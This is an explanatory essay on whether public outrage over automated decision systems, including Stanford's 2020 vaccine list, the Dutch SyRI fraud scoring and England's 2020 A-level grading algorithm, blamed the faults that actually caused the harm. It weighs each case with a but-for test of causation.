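# Whether public outrage over AI deployments has targeted the failures that mattered

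## What outrage, failure and main cause mean here

Automated systems help to decide who receives a welfare payment, who stays in jail before trial and which patient sees a doctor first. When one of them harms people in public view, the victims protest, reporters investigate and officials promise a remedy. People usually blame one fault, such as the algorithm itself, its bias against some group, an offensive reply or a company's secrecy. That fault may not have done most of the damage, which matters because remedies tend to address what people complained about. If the complaint is that a formula is biased, for example, a government may test it for bias and keep using it even though it is wrong for everybody.

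The main cause is hard to identify because such harms nearly always have several causes. One team writes the rules, another supplies the data, a manager approves the result, and a law or a shortage determines how much depends on it. The public sees a score, a chat window or a rejection letter, but the failure may be elsewhere.

### The terms

Outrage here means public anger that reaches the press, the streets, the courts or parliament and demands a remedy. It does not include grumbling among users or criticism among specialists. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related term, "public outcry", which includes protests, petitions and online backlash. The study used a language model to help classify what followed 1,060 incidents from a public repository of AI controversies. The organisation at fault made some statement in 51% of them. Only 7% led to legal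 or policy reform, 4% led to the end of a product or feature, and compensation was mentioned in 6%. The repository draws mainly on news coverage, so these figures miss changes that companies made quietly.

A failure is an avoidable fault in the tool, its data, the rules behind it or the conduct of the people in charge. Deployment is the use of an automated system on real people or real services, rather than in a laboratory test.

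An algorithm is any fixed procedure that a computer runs. In a fixed formula, people write every rule and choose every weight, such as ten points for being over 65 and five for working on a certain ward, so anyone with the formula can check the result by hand. In a learned model, a program goes through past cases, such as old benefit claims that turned out to be fraudulent, and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs match the known results as closely as possible. If the model is large, nobody can easily tell why a given person got a given result. When a fixed formula fails, somebody chose the rule that failed, but a learned model can also fail because the past cases were skewed, even if nobody chose the skew.

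A risk score is a number used to rank people by their estimated likelihood of doing something, such as reoffending or wrongly claiming benefits. Its false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who did not do the thing predicted. Even when this rate is low, most of the people flagged can be innocent. For example, if 100 of 10,000 benefit claimants are dishonest, a score that catches 80 of them with a false positive rate of 5% also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest claimants, so about 86% of the people it flags did nothing wrong.

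Validity means a tool does what it is said to do, for the people it is used on and the purpose it is used for. A score that is no better than a coin toss for men or women has no validity, even if it makes mistakes at the same rate for both. Human review means a person checks or approves what the system proposes before it takes effect.

### The test for the main cause

A failure is a main cause of a harm if removing it, with all else unchanged, would have prevented more than half of the harm. If H is the harm that happened and R is the harm that would have remained without the failure, the share that depends on the failure is (H − R) / H.

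Lawyers have long used a similar test, asking whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for what the defendant did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this the "but-for" test. Epidemiologists have a numerical version, the population attributable fraction. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, writes it as the overall risk of a disease minus the risk among people not exposed to the suspected cause, divided by the overall risk.

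### Stanford's vaccine list, December 2020

Stanford Medicine, Stanford University's hospital system, expected 5,000 doses in its first delivery of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. That was too few for everyone, so it used an algorithm to rank staff. Seven of its roughly 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who do much of the bedside work, made the first round, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). The round included some senior doctors who were seeing patients by video from home. More than 200 residents and fellows protested on 18 December, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

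The algorithm was a formula that gave points for age, job and state health guidelines. Staff aged 65 and over or 25 and under got points for age. The job points depended on how common Covid-19 was in the person's role and department, what percentage of people there tested positive, and what share of the hospital's tests came from people in that role. Totals ranged from 0 to 3.48, and a higher total meant an earlier dose. BigDATAwire (2020) remarked that two of the three job factors looked oddly similar. A chief resident told colleagues that residents scored low because they were young and had no assigned "location" in the hospital to enter in the formula.

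Managers at first blamed the algorithm, but the protesters mostly did not accept this. "Algorithms are made by people", one neurology resident said in NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020), adding that people had reviewed the results several times. Public attention still went to the formula, and some of it was based on a mistaken idea of what the formula was. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes a "rules-based formula" in its entry on the case but lists the technique as machine learning. Ross and Brodwin (2020) explained in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* that the tool had learned nothing from data and had only carried out instructions that people wrote.

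Applying the test here means replacing the computer with a clerk who adds up the same points on paper. The totals would be the same, the order of names would hardly change, and the residents would still be near the bottom. However, a clerk who met hundreds of blank location fields might have stopped to ask about them, whereas the program carried on. Filling in the blanks would have moved some residents up, though Stanford never published enough to tell how many.

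The other change to test is replacing the criteria with a ranking by actual contact with infected patients. The hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, did roughly this. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that a panel there put everyone who worked in Covid-19 units and emergency rooms in one priority group, and that nurses and medical residents made up just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated. On Stanford's second attempt, managers dropped the formula and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk, and within days more than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose. The choice of criteria, rather than the use of a computer, therefore passes the test as a main cause.

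The criteria were partly defensible. Ross and Brodwin infer that the designers mainly wanted to prevent deaths, and older people die of Covid-19 far more often. A hospital that wanted to prevent infections would have weighed the criteria differently, and either aim is reasonable. The specific failure was that the formula scored the exposure a job title implied in normal times, when many older doctors had gone home and the residents had gone to the wards. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley physician who studies medical algorithms, reviewed the formula for the San Francisco Chronicle (republished by Government Technology) and thought it gave too much weight to the risk of falling ill and too little to the risk of catching the virus.

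The lack of a check could also count as a main cause. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed the tool to staff, asked them to enter their job, age and level of training, and seen the problem very quickly. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, said that the formula did place most residents within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not noticed what would happen when only 5,000 arrived. The chief residents, however, wrote in their letter that leaders had found the error on the Tuesday, three days before the first injections, and had decided not to revise the list. The chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, declined to say whether leaders had known. He told The Stanford Daily that the lists were drafts for review, which staff then took as final. If the chief residents were right, the list was checked, and the failure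 lay with the leaders who left it unchanged.

### Cause, blame and repair

Arguments about such cases often don't distinguish between what caused the harm, who is to blame for it, and what is easiest to fix.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014) separates cause from blame by imagining a firing squad of ten marksmen, one with live bullets and nine with blanks, none of whom knows which he has. Only the man with live bullets causes the prisoner's death, but each of the ten carries a tenth of the blame, because blame depends on what a person knew when he acted. A doctor whose drug kills a patient has caused the death but may be blameless if neither he nor any competent colleague could have known of the side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causing a harm is also neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility.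 For example, courts sometimes hold people liable for what others did. At Stanford, the criteria caused most of the harm regardless of what anyone knew, but how much blame the leaders deserve depends on what they knew that Tuesday.

*What you find is not always what you fix*, an interview study with 22 Swedish accident investigators, found that many inquiries stop at "preventable causes", those for which a practical remedy is already available. An inquiry can therefore report a cause mainly because somebody knows how to remove it. Stanford dropped its vaccine distribution formula the same evening, but giving residents a say in such decisions took longer. Karen Hao, who covered the case for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents had been included in the decision-making and that staff had no means of reporting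 errors. The hospital later set up a new vaccine committee and promised the chief residents a place in hospital-level meetings. The protest got people vaccinated quickly, regardless of what the managers said about the algorithm.

### Where the test gives out

When causes interact, the test can produce two main causes or none. Halpern's standard example is a forest fire with lightning and an arsonist's match. If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, removing either one prevents it, and each gets a share of 100%. If either is enough, removing one changes nothing, and each gets a share of zero. Levine makes the same point about disease, where shares calculated for one cause at a time usually add up to more than 100%. When either cause would have been enough, courts drop the but-for test and hold both wrongdoers liable. For automated systems, it is sensible to work out how much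 harm would remain with both faults removed, and to state that neither was the main cause alone.

The result also depends on what counts as a possible cause. Levine notes that one could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over fifteen, which is true but useless. The vaccine shortage at Stanford passes the test but is just as uninformative, so a failure must be something that somebody could have done differently. Leaving out a cause is the opposite mistake. Halpern notes that a model of lung cancer that omits smoking cannot identify smoking as a cause. Likewise, if we consider only the formula at Stanford, we can find fault only with the formula.

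"Take the fault away" is also an incomplete instruction, because it doesn't specify how. Levine says the number of deaths that would disappear along with obesity depends on the method, since diet and liposuction would affect health differently. Similarly, the effect of removing an algorithm depends on what replaces it, which could be a careful panel of doctors, a harried clerk or a first-come queue.

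The last difficulty is that the test depends on how the system worked inside, which outsiders seldom know. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) reviewed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database and found that the record consists mostly of news stories. Most entries have no official investigation report of the kind that follows a transport accident. Since the database began collecting responses from developers and deployers, only 5.8% of new incidents have included such a response. The test can give a fairly firm answer where a royal commission or a parliamentary committee has taken evidence under oath, but elsewhere it gives an estimate, sometimes a loose one.

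### Four ways to miss

People can be angry at the wrong part of the system. At Stanford, they would have been if they had blamed the computer for the choice of criteria, as the managers did.

Protesters can identify the right part of a system but object to the wrong property of it. Suppose a fraud score flags one group more often than another and is little better than chance for both. If protest leads to equal flagging rates, the wrongful accusations will continue but be spread more evenly between the groups.

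The public can blame the wrong people, such as the programmers who built a tool to order or the clerk who delivers its decisions, when the damage came from the officials who ordered the tool and approved the results.

They can also focus on the wrong case, so that a small harm fills the news while a larger one goes unnoticed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it, and pass the record on. If each filter let through half, one harm in sixteen would reach the database. The harms most likely to get through are sudden, dramatic and new, and affect individual consumers who speak English, have resources and complain loudly. A slow loss spread over thousands of poor claimants is much less likely to get through. Richards and colleagues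 also found incidents where they expected a controversy and none came.

Six later cases, by date:

- 2015 to 2019: Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for raising welfare debts.
- From 2016: risk scores in American criminal courts, and the dispute over their errors for Black and white defendants.
- From 2016: chatbots that gave offensive or harmful replies.
- From the late 2010s: health triage apps, which advise people whether they need a doctor.
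- 2021: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the government resigned.
- 2026: AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, on public websites.

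## The view that outrage found failures officials denied

The most favourable view of public outrage is that it has mostly been right, because angry people pointed to serious failures while officials were still denying them. This can be true even if protesters do not name the main cause, as long as the people a system harms notice the error before the institution admits it, their anger stops the system, and the inquiry that found the cause would not have happened without that anger.

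The Stanford residents noticed the error at once because they knew who was working on the wards. People often know things about their own case that the operator of a system doesn't. A benefit claimant knows whether she lives alone, but the agency has only the addresses in its files. The agency also has a reason not to look hard for mistakes, since it may have to repay people if it finds any.

Public anger can also stop harm sooner than expert analysis. In August 2020, English students protested against exam grades calculated by an algorithm, and the government withdrew the grades within days. A bad decision keeps doing harm while experts look for its cause, so an early complaint can prevent more damage than a later, more accurate one.

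The claim that inquiries depend on outrage is harder to test. The Australian government did not concede that a Robodebt debt was unlawful until a test case was before the court. But nobody has a list of the failures that caused no outrage, so nobody knows how many of them officials found and fixed quietly.

### Kolkman's critical audience

Daan Kolkman, a Dutch researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, offers a reason why outsiders might do better than official checks. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue that two popular remedies, guidelines for developers and the publication of code, are each insufficient. Guidelines on the proper use of models go back to at least 1990, yet in 2012 the British government had to cancel a rail franchise after mistakes in the bidding process. Publishing code doesn't help if its readers can't understand it. Discrimination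 can also arise while a model is being trained, and a reviewer may then find nothing wrong in the code. Kemper and Kolkman conclude that holding an algorithm to account requires a "critical audience" of people who care enough to examine it and are willing to object.

After the exam protests, Kolkman added that developers suffer from "intellectual lock-in", a tendency to keep seeing a problem the way they first framed it, and so cannot judge their own work. He did not dismiss technical explanations, but argued that they achieve nothing until somebody engages with them critically. Some critics of the grades had done so, working from a technical report that the government had released. In *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, Stamboliev (2024) similarly argues that explainable AI, which shows how a model reached its result, is not enough to empower citizens.

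Kolkman relies mainly on one case, in which the audience was large and won. He admits that most algorithms affect small groups that are unlikely to get media support. According to the Dutch trade union FNV, 158 municipalities used a "fraud scorecard" from 2004 onwards to sort people who applied for social assistance. Applicants could come under suspicion for having once worked as a builder or hairdresser, or for living in a certain neighbourhood. The union did not open a hotline for claimants until July 2022.

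Kolkman's answer to this problem is an official watchdog for all government algorithms, which he proposed in LSE's *Is public accountability possible in algorithmic policymaking?* (2020) shortly before the exam protests. He expected it to be expensive and to have trouble with proprietary systems. An official watchdog would criticize algorithms without public anger, so the case for it is not quite a case for outrage.

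### What SyRI linked and scored

The Dutch campaign against SyRI is a good test of this view because judges examined the system at length and a minister later had to tell parliament what it had achieved. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication") was a tool for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax office, the immigration service and labour inspectors could jointly ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run it in a particular area.

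The law allowed them to link 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, education, benefits, health insurance and whether a person had to take a civic integration course. The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

A government data agency replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and merged the files. A program then compared the merged records with a list of risk indicators, which are facts that make fraud plausible. One example was two people who received benefits at different registered addresses but lived together. Another was a person who had several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles within a short time. Each indicator was worth points, and less probable facts were worth more. If a person's total reached a preset cut-off, the agency decoded the record and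 sent it to the ministry's inspectorate, where analysts decided whether to issue a risk report. Officials could keep the report for up to two years, and the law did not require them to tell the person about it.

### The campaign and the judgment

The Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had major objections early on, but the government went ahead, according to *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020). This supports Kolkman's point that expert checks are weak when nobody outside is pressing for them.

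In March 2018 a coalition sued the state over SyRI. Its members included privacy and human rights groups, the FNV, the National Clients' Council for benefit recipients, and the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, according to Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*. Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, wrote to the court in support. He argued that the system appeared to discriminate against poor people and minorities, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019).

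No claimant sued as someone SyRI had flagged. The judges dismissed the claims of two writers because neither could show that SyRI had processed their data. Officials did not have to tell flagged residents about the report, so those residents could hardly have noticed an error, and it was professional campaigners who raised the alarm.

On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges agreed with the government that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, and said that the state did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

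The judges objected mainly to SyRI's secrecy. The government had refused to disclose the indicators or the model, arguing that fraudsters would adapt. The judges therefore could not check its statement that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and residents could not contest a risk report. The secrecy could also hide bias. Officials had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the judges saw a risk that it would link people to fraud because of poverty or an immigrant background. Review by the inspectorate's analysts did not remove that risk, because their method was also secret. No independent body checked before a project began whether it needed so much data.

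The campaigners had described SyRI as an untargeted dragnet that used deep learning. The court rejected the claim that the law allowed random data collection, and it accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time. It found a risk of discrimination but did not find that discrimination had occurred, and it did not order the government to release the model. The campaigners won on only part of their complaint, that SyRI was secret and nobody could verify it.

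### Whether SyRI ever found fraud

The newspaper *De Volkskrant* looked into SyRI's results in 2019. According to DutchNews.nl (2019), it found that it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any fraud. But Privacy-Web's *SyRI algoritme dat burgers aanmerkt als hoog frauderisico* reported that SyRI had not detected a single case.

The best evidence comes from Capelle aan den IJssel, a town next to Rotterdam. Critics said that 62 of the 113 people SyRI had flagged there had broken no rules. The junior minister for social affairs, Van Ark, replied to questions from the lower house of parliament that this was a mix-up, and that the 113 files came from ordinary data sharing between agencies under Article 64 of the same law, without SyRI (Tweede Kamer, 2018). SyRI itself had produced 137 risk reports, which led to 41 addresses, and officials had since destroyed the data.

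A year later Van Ark told the Tweede Kamer (2019) that SyRI's reports had played no part in the town's investigations, because some data fields had been wrong. The ministry had received the project's final report in March 2018 but published it only in June 2019, one day before the *Volkskrant* article. Van Ark called the timing a coincidence. Two weeks after the judgment, Van Ark confirmed to the Tweede Kamer (2020) that, as far as anyone could trace, SyRI had led to no investigations in Capelle. A draft of the report had said so and explained that SyRI had mostly turned up information the agencies already had. The final version left this out, and Van Ark could not find out why.

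The critics had the wrong figure but were right to suspect that SyRI was not working, and the ministry had held a report on the project for more than a year. This strongly supports the view that outrage found failures officials denied, but the evidence comes from only one of the five projects that began after SyRI got its own legislation.

The same figures, however, are awkward for the campaign if the harm is the investigation of people who had done nothing wrong. All 62 of those cases in Capelle came from ordinary data sharing and would have happened without SyRI, so SyRI's share of that harm is zero by the test for a main cause. Its share is much larger if the harm is the secret linking and scoring of residents' data.

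### What came back

The judgment struck down the articles on SyRI but left Article 64, the legal basis for the ordinary data sharing. The anti-fraud teams that used this article dated from 2003. *Onderweg naar een toekomstbestendige LSI* (Berkhout, ten Hoor and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation of these teams, mentions a 2013 memo whose writers expected SyRI to solve a shortage of capacity for analysis. SyRI was therefore added to an existing policy, which continued without it.

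One project ran in Overvecht, a poor district of Utrecht, from December 2019 to March 2022, according to the city government (Gemeente Utrecht, 2022). Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that agencies had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods in the same way. The agencies' risk indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. A mother in Zaandam said inspectors had gone through the family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

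The government denied that this was SyRI under another name. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer (2023) that SyRI had pooled everyone's data to search for suspects, whereas in these projects each agency brought its own suspicious addresses to discuss at a meeting. The methods do differ, but the ministers also admitted that until July 2020 the benefits office had chosen addresses partly by a risk score from the model at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal.

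OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* argues from this history that court victories over individual systems "ring hollow" while politicians still treat poor people and immigrants as suspects. Its main example is a bill that opponents called "Super-SyRI", which would let public bodies and private parties pool even more data. The bill became the Data Processing by Partnerships Act and took effect on 1 March 2025.

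The nickname is only partly fair. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the act covers four existing healthcare and security partnerships and targets organised crime and money laundering, not ordinary benefit claims. Computable reports that, unlike the SyRI legislation, it requires officials to notify people when exchanging their data. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* says that legislators amended the bill after criticism, and that the Council of State then found its requirements largely met. The FNV and the National Clients' Council still opposed the bill.

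The neighbourhood checks eventually ended. After the Lighthouse investigation, the government commissioned an outside review. According to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the review concluded that the teams had or were developing safeguards for privacy and against discrimination. In May 2025 the minister told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that the steering group behind the teams had a new name and had stopped targeting neighbourhoods, an approach for which its members no longer had enough support. It would organise projects by theme instead, still under Article 64, and would start those involving data sharing only once the safeguards were in place. One theme under consideration was migrant workers.

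### Why an alarm need not be a diagnosis

Defenders of outrage can reply that it only needs to show that something is wrong, and that the people who respond must find the exact failure. The campaigners showed that SyRI was unaccountable, and the court stopped it. If ministers then kept the policy behind it, the ministers are at fault. Reporters also raised concerns about the neighbourhood checks, and these ended too, although the minister did not credit the press in the letter and the checks ended more than five years after the judgment.

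This reply would fail if those who respond to outrage usually assume that it has correctly identified the cause of the harm. They would then remove the fault that people complained about, declare the matter closed and leave the harm at roughly its old level. The government's neighbourhood checks are some evidence of this, since they continued for years after 2020 even though SyRI had been removed.

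The reply would also fail if public alarm were a poor guide to harm. This would be the case if people protested harmless systems as often as harmful ones, or if comparable failures were investigated and fixed just as quickly without publicity. The fraud scorecard gives reason for caution, because 158 municipalities used it and there were only five SyRI projects, yet SyRI was the one that ended up in court.

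## The view that outrage blamed algorithms for human decisions

Other critics accept that public anger often starts from real harm, but think the public then blames the wrong party. They argue that people complain about "the algorithm" while overlooking the officials who ordered it, chose its goal and approved its results. This suits the officials, who can scrap the algorithm and carry on as before. Stanford's managers also blamed an algorithm for their vaccine list, though the residents mostly rejected that excuse.

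The leading example is the grades students in England received in August 2020, after the government cancelled their exams. Freeguard, writing for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, argued in *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco* that blaming the algorithm was "too easy and completely wrong" because humans chose the rules and the data. Nerlich (2020) added in *Mutant algorithms* that it is easier to blame a machine than a person who should have known better.

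These critics are right about the grades only if a human decision caused most of the harm and talk of the algorithm hid that decision.

### The minister's instruction

A levels are the exams that most English students heading for university take at 18. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and many university offers depend on them. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's A levels and GCSEs, the exams students take at 16, because of the pandemic.

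On 31 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, sent England's exam regulator, Ofqual, a formal direction to produce grades from teachers' judgements and other evidence (*Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, 2020). Ofqual was to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Students could appeal if they thought the process had used the wrong data or gone wrong in their case, but not because they disagreed with a teacher's judgement of their ability. Anyone unhappy with a grade could sit an exam later. Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that it would have due regard to the direction, and opened a consultation on how to apply it.

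Ofqual wanted a grade to be worth the same in 2020 as in 2019. This was a reasonable goal in itself, because universities and employers compare applicants from different years.

### From a school's past results to a student's grade

Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject, and to rank all the students at their school who were taking that subject. It trusted the rankings more because research suggested that teachers are good at comparing students but tend to be optimistic when they predict grades.

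Ofqual then used a fixed formula to decide how many of each grade a school would get. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) uses the example of a school with 35 students in a subject to show how the share who get a B or better is calculated.

1. Take the school's results in the subject for the last three years. Of its 89 past students, 38 got a B or better, which is 42.7%.
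2. Sort past students across the country into ten bands by their average GCSE grade, and find what share of each band got each A-level grade in the subject. In the example, 94.5% of the top band got a B or better, against 4.1% of the bottom band.
3. Use these national shares to work out how the school's students should have done, given their GCSEs. For the past students the answer is 38.3%, and for the 2020 students it is 43.7%, so the 2020 group looks a little stronger.
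4. Add the difference to the school's past result, but scale it down if some students have no GCSE record. Here 31 of the 35 have one, which is 89%.

The sum is 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%. That is 16.6 students out of 35, which Ofqual rounded to 17. Ofqual did the same sum for every grade, then used the teachers' ranking to assign the grades. The students ranked first to third got an A*, the next five an A, the next nine a B, and so on down to the student ranked 35th, who failed.

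Finally, Ofqual gave every student in the country a notional mark based on their rank and their school's predicted grades. It then moved the grade boundaries until the national results in each subject matched a national prediction. Students close to a boundary were the first to move up or down a grade.

For a group of this size, the formula did not use teachers' predicted grades. The student ranked 35th would have failed even if the teacher had expected a C. If nobody at a school had got an A* in the previous three years, and the new students had similar GCSEs to their predecessors, the formula predicted no A*, however good the best student was.

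### Small classes and who gained from them

The formula needs a reasonable number of students, since three years of results from a class of four are a poor guide to how the next four students will do. Ofqual therefore measured the size of each group by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the past entry, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. If the result was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. Above 15, only the formula counted. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual combined the teachers' grades and the formula on a sliding scale, so that at 10 each counted for half.

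Because teachers were optimistic, students in small classes benefited from this, as Ofqual knew beforehand they would. Ofqual considered marking down the larger classes to balance the national totals, but decided doing so would be unfair to the students in them and let overall results rise instead.

Small classes are more common in some subjects and types of school than in others. Ofqual classed 69% of the schools entering students for music as having a small group, compared with 9% for mathematics. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that about 8% of A-level entries (one student taking one subject) at fee-charging independent schools were in small groups. The share was about 4% at academies, which are state schools outside local council control, and under 1% at sixth-form colleges, which teach large numbers of 16- to 18-year-olds. Under Ofqual's method, the share of A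 and A* grades rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.2 at sixth-form colleges.

Private schools' advantage came from a sensible statistical rule, generous teachers and the smaller classes that richer schools can afford. Nobody designed the formula to favour private schools, and school type was not one of its inputs.

### How accurate it was

Ofqual tested the method by using it to predict the 2019 grades, which it already knew. The prediction was exactly right for 68% of entries in history, 61% in mathematics, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. It was within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. The test assumed that the teachers' rankings were correct. Real rankings contained mistakes, so the real grades were probably less accurate.

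Ofqual's defence was that ordinary marking is also imprecise. Two examiners marking the same essay often disagree, and the chance that a student gets the grade a senior examiner would have given was similar to the algorithm's accuracy. This is a fair point about the size of the error, but a student with a badly marked essay can ask for it to be re-marked, and students in 2020 had no essay to re-mark.

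A more sophisticated formula would not have helped much. Ofqual compared eleven formulas, and in biology the best six each predicted between 65% and 66% of grades exactly.

Bias is harder to judge. Ofqual found no evidence that its calculated grades had introduced any. Its annex *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that Ofqual lowered teachers' grades by similar amounts for richer and poorer students. Richer students lost slightly more at A and A*, and poorer students lost slightly more at lower grades. Freeguard's objection was about strong students at weak schools and students at schools that had improved quickly. An average over all poor students can look fine even if the method fails the best student in each poor school.

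### The protest and the "mutant algorithm"

When A-level results came out on 13 August 2020, Ofqual had lowered 39.1% of grades from what teachers had proposed, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Since most students take several A levels, about two in three had at least one grade lowered. In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August*, Williamson (2020) wrote that his overriding priority was for grades to reflect the work students had put in.

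Students in London chanted "Fuck the algorithm" outside the education department, but they were angry about more than the technology. *A-level results* (Elbanna and Engesmo, 2020) describes protests against a system biased against students from poorer backgrounds, and notes that Education Secretary Gavin Williamson admitted to "significant inconsistencies". On 17 August, four days after results day, Ofqual announced that students would get the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher.

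On 26 August the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in the East Midlands that their grades "were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm". Two weeks earlier he had called the system robust. Nerlich searched a newspaper database for "mutant algorithm" and got almost 150 results, all but one about the grades. Nerlich reads the remark as part of a habit of shifting blame, since it made a policy sound like an accident from outside.

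It is less clear that anyone believed the government when it blamed the algorithm. Nerlich's examples include the *Irish Times*, which called the mutant algorithm the government's "latest scapegoat", and a reader of *The Independent* who thought the real problem was a "mutant prime minister". But officials suffered the consequences more than ministers did. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, and the education department's most senior civil servant, Jonathan Slater, both left their posts within three weeks of results day, while Williamson stayed for another year.

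### What the switch did

The teacher's grade was the final grade for 97.8% of A-level entries. The share of grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points from 2019. It would have risen by 2.4 points under Ofqual's method, and it had changed by about 1 point between 2018 and 2019.

Teachers could produce a rise like this without cheating. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a student would do on a good day. If ten students each have a 60% chance of an A, a teacher can reasonably predict an A for all of them, but only about six would get one in an exam.

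The gap between types of school at the top grades was already wide, and it grew. Ofqual's figures for the percentage of grades at A or above are:

| Type of school or college | 2019 exams | Ofqual's method | Final grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 43.3 | 48.7 | 60.4 |
| Academies | 23.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 |
| Comprehensive schools | 19.5 | 22.1 | 32.7 |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9 | 22.0 | 31.5 |
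| Further education colleges | 12.3 | 13.7 | 23.9 |

Independent schools were 20.2 points ahead of academies in 2019. Their lead would have been 23.3 points under Ofqual's method, and was 24.5 after the switch. The protesters had objected to an advantage for private schools, and the remedy made it slightly larger at this level. But at C or above, the gap between independent schools and further education colleges shrank from 23 points to about 16, largely because independent schools had little room left to improve.

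School type is only a rough guide to a student's background. Ofqual also compared students by sex, ethnicity, first language, special needs and poverty, and its *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020) reported no systemic disadvantage. According to Education Business' *Poorer pupils not disadvantaged by exam outcomes* (2020), the same research found that the calculated grades would have followed earlier years' patterns more closely than the final grades did, though the differences were small.

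The switch also brought back a problem that the formula was meant to solve. Some teachers graded more generously than others, so students with strict teachers now competed for university places against students with lenient ones. The higher grades also lasted into the next year. In December Ofqual (2020) told Williamson that it expected the 2021 results to look very similar to those of 2020, and that students would not need to show as much knowledge as in 2019 to get the same grade.

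### Which human decision did the damage

The figures support the critics' account of why grades were lowered. Teachers put 64.9% of entries at B or above, against 51.1% in 2019. Matching the 2019 results exactly would have meant lowering results by a total of about 52 grades for every 100 entries, counting a fall from A to C as two grades. Ofqual's method lowered them by about 41. A committee working by hand under the same instruction would have had to lower them by at least as much. The instruction to hold grades near those of earlier years, rather than the use of a computer, therefore passes the test for a main cause.

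However, the instruction determined only how many students would lose a grade, and the formula determined which ones. The protesters complained that a good student at a poor school had no chance. That complaint was about the formula, so they were not simply confused in directing their anger at it.

Holding grades steady was also an old policy. Exam boards use similar national predictions every year to help set grade boundaries, and students rarely protest. In a normal year, though, a student's own exam papers decide their national standing, whereas in 2020 the school's record mostly decided it.

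Officials gave individual students grades based on evidence about groups, and left them no quick way to show that they were exceptions. Williamson had limited appeals to errors in the process, and the formula had worked as designed, so a brilliant student at a weak school had few grounds for appeal. The later exams would not come in time for many who needed a university place that autumn. This was an avoidable human decision. Freeguard notes that the Royal Statistical Society and parliament's education committee had both warned the government about the problems.

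If harm means getting a different grade from the one a student would have earned in an exam, there is no way to tell which students were harmed, because nobody sat the exam. Many of the lowered grades were probably right, and many of the restored ones were probably too high.

### Whom people blamed

*The algorithm will screw you* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2023) examined how 18,239 tweets about the grades assigned blame. The researchers combined computer searches for word patterns with a close reading of the grammar to see who does what to whom. The algorithm is the actor in "The algorithm ruined my grades", the regulator is the actor in "Ofqual ruined my grades", and "my grades got ruined" names no actor. They found that Twitter users presented the algorithm, the government and Ofqual as potentially responsible, and put little blame on students. They concluded that this variety of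 wording obscures who is to blame.

This only partly supports the critics, because people blamed the government and the regulator as well as the algorithm. The wording of a complaint is also an uncertain guide to what its writer believes. Someone who writes that the algorithm ruined everything may know who ordered it.

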